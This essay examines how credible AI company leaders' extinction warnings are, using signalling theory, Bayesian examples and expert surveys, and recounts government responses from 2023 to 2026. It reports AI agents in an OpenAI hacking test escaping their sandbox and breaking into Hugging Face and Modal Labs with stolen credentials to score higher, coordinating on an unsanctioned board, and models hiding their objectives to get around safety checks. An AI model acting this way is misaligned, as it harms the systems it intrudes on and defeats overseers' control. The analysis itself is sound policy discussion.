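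In Spence's model, an expensive signal is convincing only if a pretender loses more by sending it than an honest person does. A company that delays a model loses the same revenue whether or not it thinks the model is dangerous, but it expects to avoid a possible disaster only if it does think so. The delay is therefore a better signal than the lost revenue alone suggests, unless the company wanted to postpone the release anyway.

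Randall Calvert's *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) explains why a biased adviser might be worth consulting at all, which neither model does. It starts from the fact that advisers reduce complicated evidence to a simple recommendation. Suppose the evidence of danger scores between 0 and 10. A neutral adviser recommends controls when the score is above 5, but an adviser who profits from the technology does so only when it is above 8. If the profiting adviser recommends controls, the official learns that the score is above 8, rather than only above 5, as with the neutral adviser. An official who is inclined to leave the technology alone may therefore learn more from an adviser who shares that inclination.

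The same adviser's reassurance is almost worthless, because it shows only that the score is not above 8. By this reasoning, officials learned little when Yann LeCun of Meta called the fear of an AI takeover ridiculous. According to Alexander, LeCun now runs a $3 billion AI company and still isn't worried. His interest in the company is no reason to ignore his arguments, which people can judge without trusting him.

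Calvert's argument requires the official to know which way the adviser is biased. People knew that cigarette companies wanted them to think smoking was safe, but they disagree about which way AI companies are biased.

### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule quantifies that disagreement. Under the rule, a warning should raise someone's belief in a danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it is not, and a bigger difference should raise that belief more. The numbers that follow are invented.

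Suppose 100 of 1,000 new technologies pose a serious risk, and an outside advocate warns about 90 percent of those and 70 percent of the rest. The advocate then gives 720 warnings, of which 90 are correct and 630 are mistaken. An official who hears one of these warnings should raise the estimated chance that the technology poses a serious risk from 10 percent to only 12.5 percent.

Makers are reluctant to warn about their own products even when the risk is serious. In this example, a maker who gains nothing by warning does so with probability 0.6 when the risk is serious and 0.1 when it is not. That produces 60 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so a warning should raise the official's belief that the risk is serious to 40 percent. The maker misses more real dangers than the advocate did, but is more believable because it raises far fewer false alarms.

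The maker will warn more often about technologies that aren't seriously dangerous if warnings attract investors or helpful regulations. If the probability of a false alarm rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the maker gives 360 false warnings along with the 60 correct ones, and a warning raises belief in the danger to only 14.3 percent.

| Chance that the maker warns when the risk is not serious | Belief after the warning |
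|---|---|
| 0.05 | 57 percent |
| 0.1 | 40 percent |
| 0.2 | 25 percent |
| 0.4 | 14.3 percent |
| 0.6 | 10 percent |

The dispute about the company heads' motives is thus largely about how likely they would have been to warn even if the risk were not serious. If that probability is above about 0.47, an official would learn more from the outside advocate. At 0.6, an official would learn nothing from the maker's warning, because the maker gives it equally often whether or not the risk is serious.

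This is slightly too simple, because a maker who gains from warnings would also be more willing to mention a real danger. If the chance of a correct warning rose from 0.6 to 0.9 while the chance of a false alarm rose to 0.4, belief would reach 20 percent instead of 14.3. How much a warning raises belief depends on the ratio between the two chances.

A false alarm can also be an honest mistake. Company heads who sincerely overestimate the danger raise the rate of false alarms, as do those who exaggerate it to win business. Even complete proof that Amodei or Altman means every word would not settle how much their warnings should count, because they might have been just as worried if the danger were small. Critics who accuse them of cynicism and defenders who point to their sincerity both tend to overlook this.

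By the same arithmetic, if the advocate in the example declined to warn about a technology, the official's belief that it was dangerous should fall to 3.6 percent. If Yudkowsky announced that AI was safe, that would be more informative than another warning from him.

### Hundreds of signatures

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* describes its signatories as "a historic coalition of experts", but how much each additional name adds to the evidence depends on how independently the signatories decided. If three makers like the reluctant one in the example warned independently, belief would rise from 10 percent to 96 percent. If each would sign only when the other two did, three signatures would be no stronger evidence than one, and belief would rise only to 40 percent.

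The company heads' warnings were far from independent. They signed a text that somebody else had written, and they did so on the same day. Amodei had worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and many of the signatories had read the same books and papers. Their agreement still has some value as evidence, since each of them could have refused, as LeCun and Meta's chief executive did. Officials also learned from it that rival companies would not contradict one another in public.

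Later endorsements raise the same difficulty. After Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans, other prominent researchers supported him. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes one of them, Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a nonprofit, so he was not speaking for a company. But Alexander also quotes a 2017 interview in which Amodei said that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Christiano. The two could still have reached the same conclusion separately, but one shouldn't treat them as unconnected sources.

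### Knowing the product and knowing the future

Company heads and their staff are reliable sources on what AI can do now because they have inside knowledge. That knowledge is less helpful for a warning of extinction, which is a forecast.

Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such figures sound scientific and lend authority to a wild claim without any data behind them. (When she repeats Hubinger's figure, she changes the deadline to 2030.) She is right that nobody has measured the probability of an event that has never happened, but the estimate isn't necessarily meaningless. People regularly have to estimate the odds of unprecedented events, and some do it better than others.

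The company heads' forecasts have been fairly accurate when someone could check them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Experienced geopolitical forecasters, the public and AI researchers had all underestimated the pace. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he has some stake in the result, but he scored his own predictions as too slow.

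That record makes it harder to dismiss the company heads' claims about the power of their next models. It is much weaker evidence about whether powerful models would kill people, which depends on how the systems behave, who uses them and how governments respond. No one, including the company heads, has a record of accurate forecasts on those questions.

Gary Marcus, who testified alongside Altman in 2023, makes a similar distinction about Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defends Coxon against people who called him an entry-level employee, pointing out that he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic. Marcus considers him well placed to describe what people in those companies are thinking, but regards some of his claims as speculative and others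 as outside his expertise, and thinks the media rarely tell the difference. Coxon's account is therefore stronger evidence that many insiders are frightened than that their fears are justified.

### Researchers outside the companies

One way to avoid the problem of the makers' motives is to ask people who have less to gain. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 survey received responses from 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation, according to Alexander. Over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That figure includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Seventy-two percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

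AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the surveys are very similar from one round to the next. The 2023 round shows how much the wording can matter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives three versions of the extinction question, each put to different participants. One asked about "future AI advances" in general, one added a limit of 100 years, and one asked about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median answer was 5 percent to the general question but 10 percent to the one about losing control. That is odd, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe. It suggests that many respondents had no settled figure in mind and arrived at one partly because of how the question was worded.

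The median and the average were also far apart. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an average of 16.2 percent for the general question, three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors reported that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The 2024 result is therefore at or slightly above the top of the 2023 range, and sceptics and believers could both quote the series accurately.

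Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. The 10 percent answer gives this criticism some support. People who worry about extinction may also be more likely to answer a survey about the future of AI. The audience at the public discussion at Harvard was an extreme example of such self-selection. Its average estimate for a similar question was 50.5 percent before the speakers began.

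Smaller surveys have had similar results to the large ones. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78 percent of 111 experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many of them knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, so people can evidently be expert in building AI without being expert in its dangers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 risks and judged that 18 of them had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But that study counted a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, and it ran in three rounds so that experts could revise their answers after seeing other people's. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that by November 2026 more than half of the researchers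 in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI.

Alexander concludes that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. The survey figures he quotes don't compare the two groups, so they support only the weaker claim that serious concern is common among people who don't work for the companies. The researchers who answered in 2024 had also had a year to absorb the company heads' warnings. But Grace and her colleagues ran the 2022 round before ChatGPT's release and the extinction statement, and the median answer to the general question was already 5 percent. The company heads made that concern much better known, but they didn't create it.

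The motives of company heads matter less than either side in the argument assumes, because an official who ignored all of the company heads' statements would still have had to explain why so many AI researchers thought a catastrophe was possible.

### Political cover

Officials can also use a maker's warning whether or not they believe it. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame than winning credit. People who had worked on asteroids knew that a minister who proposes spending money on a hypothetical catastrophe can look foolish. The minister can also look hostile to a successful industry. Quoting the industry protects against both charges, because it is hard to accuse a politician of panicking about a product when its manufacturer sounds more worried, or of attacking companies that have asked for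 rules.

Even when outside advocates are right and have better arguments, they can't give officials this protection. An official who quoted Yudkowsky in March 2023 would have had to defend him. After 30 May, the same official could quote three chief executives and two Turing Award winners and let them defend the warning.

Von der Leyen already wanted to regulate AI, and in her speeches she seems to have used the makers' warnings to answer critics who said Brussels was stifling the industry. The British government probably needed this political cover more, because a Conservative prime minister who wanted to attract technology companies could not easily have held a summit on catastrophic risk if those companies had objected.

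Officials who quoted the company heads' warnings in 2023 may have done so because they were persuaded, because they wanted to justify something they already meant to do, or both. Their speeches would read much the same in each case, so the quotations show that officials found the warnings useful, but not that they found them convincing.

A warning can also give officials cover for inaction. Sunak quoted the extinction statement and said in the same speech that the government would not rush to regulate. An official who repeats a grave warning and meets the people who gave it appears to take the matter seriously, and can then leave the companies to police themselves on the grounds that they are obviously worried.

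A maker's warning gives politicians cover only as long as the public thinks the maker is speaking against its own interest. Once people suspect that the companies want the rules for their own benefit, a politician who quotes the companies looks like their ally. Sacks called Amodei's November 2026 plan an attempt at regulatory capture, which made it riskier for other officials to cite Amodei, whether or not the accusation was fair.

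## What governments did after the warnings, 2023 to 2026

Governments began responding to the company heads' warnings within weeks in 2023. By 2026 they had produced summits, institutes and signed promises, but very little law. The largest exception is the European Union's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed before ChatGPT existed. Another is a California law, passed in September 2025, that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable, although federal export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for several weeks in 2026.

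### Promises and an executive order

On 21 July 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement, seven companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, with no penalties for breaking them. They promised to test models before release with outside help, protect the files that contain a trained model, and help people recognise AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House (2024) announced one more the following July.

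President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used a law from the Korean War to make developers tell the government when they were training a very large model and share the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^26 arithmetic operations, which no model was then known to have reached. Altman had asked the Senate in May for an agency that could license the most capable systems, but the order only required developers to report what they were doing.

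Most of the order gave instructions to federal agencies. According to a list of actions kept by the American Presidency Project, agencies would require the researchers they fund to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow a screening framework. Officials had also used conditions on grants to control gene-splicing in 1976.

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. The institutes had staff who could test frontier AI for dangerous abilities, but they depended on companies to hand over their models and could not block a release. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below limits that the companies would set themselves.

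### The turn towards opportunity

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later the French government held the next summit in Paris and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. Within months Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and the United States had renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though both continued to test models.

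In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. Its introduction, as reproduced by Chiang, gives the president's aim as "global AI dominance". At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the American delegation set out its "rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). MeriTalk compared the New Delhi Declaration with the Bletchley Declaration and found that the emphasis had moved from safety to industry-led voluntary measures, close to the Trump administration's position.

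The company heads hadn't withdrawn their warnings, so a maker's warning evidently can't keep a problem on the agenda when a new government doesn't want it there. Kingdon would have attributed this to the politics stream. The reversal also shows how fragile the 2023 measures were, since a president can cancel an executive order quickly and without the vote in Congress that repealing a statute requires.

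### The summer of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that this disclosure prompted the administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, under which officials drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. They kept the framework confidential, and in September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

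The government could also compel companies to act. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. The administration had opposed AI regulation for eighteen months, but it was now deciding which models people could use, with few published rules.

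On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. This process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, became the main worry in the warnings that followed.

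On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its own agents had broken into other companies' computers during a test of their hacking skills. The agents found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet from a sealed environment. To score higher on the test, they then used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also got into a second company, Modal Labs. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, contained it and told the police days before OpenAI realised that its test was responsible. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

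Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some of its training. PBS notes that OpenAI and Anthropic announced their escapes about a week apart, and that Anthropic's was similar but less serious.

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company staff, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The signatories asked the US government for tools to slow AI, which would come from an international effort, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day later. According to a tally he quotes, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signatories included almost 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's.

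The companies were closely involved in what the press called an employees' letter. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Like those on the extinction statement, the signatures were therefore far from independent, but they still showed the government that senior people at competing companies wanted the same thing.

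### September 2026

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. His argument, as reported in Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, is more careful than the headline. He said the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he didn't call it fake. He also said that researchers carried on because they thought a rival would go faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested.

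The next day Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Coxon was right. He gave his estimate of the chance of extinction and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a plan to ensure that an AI far more capable than people pursues the goals its makers intended. He added that Anthropic was trying its best.

Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, some people took Hubinger's reply as a blunder and others as marketing. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited other senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". With 51 days left before the midterm elections, members of Congress also begged Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session so that they could act, as Berkowitz reports.

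In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing down AI development. The same day, Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, endorsed the essay, Altman agreed, and Hassabis said the direction was right. Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones of that time. He now favored slowing down because AI had begun to speed up AI development, and because he thought a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

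His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with the access of employees, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and OpenAI said it would follow.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support.
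- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) gives his order of difficulty, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, through shared testing before release, to a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

Trump responded by calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported on 14 September. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "rejects" any global attempt to regulate AI. He also said his government would be very careful.

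The next day Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting that France had called. The Council had held formal meetings on AI in July 2023 and December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), but this was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Bengio, now co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI, spoke first and told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent", quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The head of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked, also spoke.

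*Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman rejected any level of catastrophic risk, whether estimated at 10 percent or 0.1 percent. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common standards for testing models and a fast system for reporting incidents. It also reports that Amodei proposed ways for governments to check what a model can do and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI for biological weapons. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that both companies had released new models since their calls to slow down. Neither company had offered to stop, so the releases were consistent with what they had promised, but they show how little the promise restricted the companies.

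The governments in the room disagreed. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, France's foreign minister called for common rules within the UN and a global system of AI governance, and Britain's said that AI's benefits depended on regulation. China's ambassador spoke in general terms about cooperation and balancing development with security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide on its own controls. The United States, Russia and China can each veto a Council resolution, so any of them could have blocked a binding one even if the four speakers had given unanimous advice.

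### The accord

On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The six were Amodei, Musk, Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check again, and have a committee of independent directors make sure problems get fixed.

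The signatories agreed that these measures might one day belong in law, but the accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The accord had some value. Altman had asked for outside audits in 2023, and Meta and Nvidia had now promised them alongside the companies that had been asking. But companies choose their own auditors under the accord, and nobody can punish a company that skips its audit. The promises were more detailed than the first White House commitments three years earlier, but no more enforceable.

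Voters seem to have wanted more than this. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73 percent worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). A Quinnipiac poll the same month found 73 percent somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*). These polls don't show how many people would base their vote on the issue.

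### Paris, New York and 30 November

Trump's tone changed more than his policy. In October he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

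On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November Guterres called on all countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. As UN Secretary-General, he can't make governments negotiate one.

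A week later, on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, the companies tried again. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible American law that would include his risk assessments, audits and waiting period, and would put evaluators inside the companies. He wanted the government to be able to block a training run or a release, and argued that only a law could make every company comply, as VandeHei and Allen report. Altman and Brockman proposed a series of limits on AI's abilities and wanted companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each one. They warned that humans might not be able to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was too far beyond their understanding.

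| Date | Text | Main content | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Testing before release, security, labelling | The companies that signed, by promise |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Reports on very large training runs | Developers in the US, until January 2025 |
| 28 July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | US support for tools that could slow AI | Nobody |
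| 12 September 2026 | Amodei's first essay | Outside evaluators inside companies, then wider agreements | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promise, to the evaluators only |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Four layers of controls and audits | Six companies, "morally" |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Incident alerts, some outside testing | Six countries and ten companies, by promise |
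| 23 November 2026 | Guterres's call | A global framework within a year | Nobody |
| 30 November 2026 | Amodei's second essay | A federal law | Nobody unless Congress acts, though Anthropic has begun to follow parts of it |
| 30 November 2026 | OpenAI's memo | Shared limits on AI's abilities | Nobody |

### Why so little became law

American officials fear that China would overtake a slower United States, and the company heads partly share that fear. In September Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed. He also argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would do little strategic harm, and compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Those treaties depended on both sides being able to count missiles. Nobody has yet shown that one country can reliably check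 how fast another is training AI.

During a state visit by Xi Jinping in September, the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. But within weeks Trump turned down calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

Opposition inside the US government mattered at least as much as China. The White House's proposal for a national AI law would create no new regulator and would override state laws, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted it by July. Any stricter bill would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Abroad, the administration used its role as G20 host to shift attention to productivity, competitiveness and growth, the subjects that open the text ministers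 issued in North Carolina on 2 September (G20 Research Group's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026)).

Guterres called for a global governance system at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July, as Brookings (2026) notes. The Security Council has also debated AI repeatedly and issued statements, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026). A UN body can meet without American agreement much more easily than it can make rules that bind American companies.

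The companies were divided too, which gave officials who didn't want to act a reason to wait. Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), even though Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter. That summer many technology companies also signed a letter defending AI models that anyone can download. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had not signed it and that the company published its own position three days later, stressing the danger of misuse.

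Even the people who wanted a slowdown hadn't agreed on what it would involve. Mowshowitz thinks the July letter was deliberately vague and was right to be, because a more explicit text would have lost signatures. Nate Soares, whom he quotes, complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer either to models that hack other companies now or to future ones that replace humanity. The first risk calls for better security and the second might call for not building the technology, so legislators could not draft one bill from the phrase.

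The proposals of 30 November were more exact but exposed the same difficulty. Altman and Brockman's limits require a measure of how capable a model is. According to The Next Web, they suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. The two companies that most wanted a limit therefore still disagreed about how to measure capability. There is more hope of overcoming this obstacle than the others, because engineers can work on it without waiting for an election or a treaty.

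### Whether incidents did more than warnings

In 2020, several policymakers interviewed by Nathan and Hyams expected governments to act only after a disaster. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it seems to have changed what powerful people said and did more than any letter had. Amodei named it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, and it alarmed Altman enough that he paused some of OpenAI's work. The signatories of the White House accord promised to keep their models from being able to "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which describes what had happened in July rather than what the extinction statement warned of.

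The July letter is harder to attribute to the incident because it came out only a week later, and collecting more than a thousand signatures from rival companies probably took longer than that.

Congress and the public don't fit the pattern so well. Members began begging Johnson to keep the House in session seven weeks after the break-in became public, in the same week as Coxon's post. Lichtenberg (2026) remarks in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people had long been making versions of Coxon's point. The approaching election may explain some of the sudden interest. But readers in September could also connect a warning about losing control with machines that had escaped control that summer, which readers of the 2023 statement could not. Here the event prepared people for the warning, the reverse of Kingdon's observation about focusing events.

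The two are also hard to separate because much of what outsiders know about the incidents comes from the companies. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July was itself a kind of maker's warning, but it was about something that had already happened and that other people could check. Hugging Face had found the intruders on its own systems, and METR investigated what the agents had done.

The government acted soonest and most forcefully after Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos in April, although no accident had occurred. Anthropic had said Mythos could already break into software, and officials had existing export controls and security agencies to deal with that kind of danger. They have no equivalent tools for a system that might escape human control in a few years, and Congress has not created any.

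## What warning costs those who give it

Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos led the government to start policing new models, and the company soon had to withdraw two of its own. A warning can therefore be expensive for its maker, but the expense is evidence of sincerity only if the maker expected it, and Anthropic probably didn't. The costs that AI companies and their staff have knowingly accepted range from almost nothing to most of one family's savings.

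Signing the extinction statement did the company heads almost no harm, and it put them on a list with Turing Award winners. The main danger was that it would scare off customers or investors, and it didn't. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, the company's value rose from about $17 billion to more than $850 billion within four years of releasing ChatGPT.

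A promise to spend money is a better signal if the company keeps it. In July 2023, five weeks after the statement, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI far more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The Florida Attorney General, relying on reporting in the New Yorker, alleges that the team got 1 to 2 percent, mostly on the oldest machines. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. Its head, Jan Leike, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

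### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This includes a prospectus listing "risk factors", the important reasons the shares are speculative or risky. In its filing of 26 October 2026, Anthropic wrote among its risk factors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company shared this concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, called the disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public.

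Risk factors inform buyers and also protect the company from lawsuits. Under the Securities Act of 1933, if a registration statement contains an important falsehood or a misleading omission, people who bought the shares can sue the company for their losses without proving that it meant to deceive them. A company that gave a specific warning can argue that it had told buyers about the risk. Courts have long accepted this defence for forecasts that turn out badly. The defence is weaker if the warning was vague boilerplate, and a company risks liability if it describes something as a possibility when it has already happened.

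Lawyers therefore tend to list every risk they can think of. The IPO expert Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. The SEC doesn't vouch for their contents, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy.

The website The State of AI is only half right to argue that talk of existential risk had few drawbacks for Anthropic, and was even useful as marketing, until the company had to repeat it under legal liability. That liability mostly punishes leaving a risk out, and no shareholder will sue Anthropic because a catastrophe it warned of didn't happen. Amodei's earlier warnings, which had done him little harm, made it close to compulsory for the prospectus to include the risk, because he had publicly put the chance that AI destroys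 humanity at between 10 and 25 percent and avoiding the subject would have invited a lawsuit.

Some less dramatic passages are better evidence because they describe what Anthropic can observe now. The company wrote that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. It also said that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. Customers don't like to read that about a product, but knowingly leaving it out would have been a legal risk.

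Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing plays down the danger. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter, and understates how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety. He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. He also reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Amodei wants the law to limit how fast this same process moves.

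Nolan and Mowshowitz can both be right. The filing is extraordinary compared with other prospectuses, because few companies going public have mentioned the end of humanity, but it is rather mild for a company whose chief executive gives such odds.

Anthropic also told investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Some of this had already happened. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the government use them for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic lost this business because it refused a customer's terms, not because it warned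 of extinction. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and called the government's actions retaliatory, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

The warnings do not seem to have deterred investors. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might discount the shares because Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, must balance their interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. In November the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It might have raised more without the warnings, but there is no way to test this.

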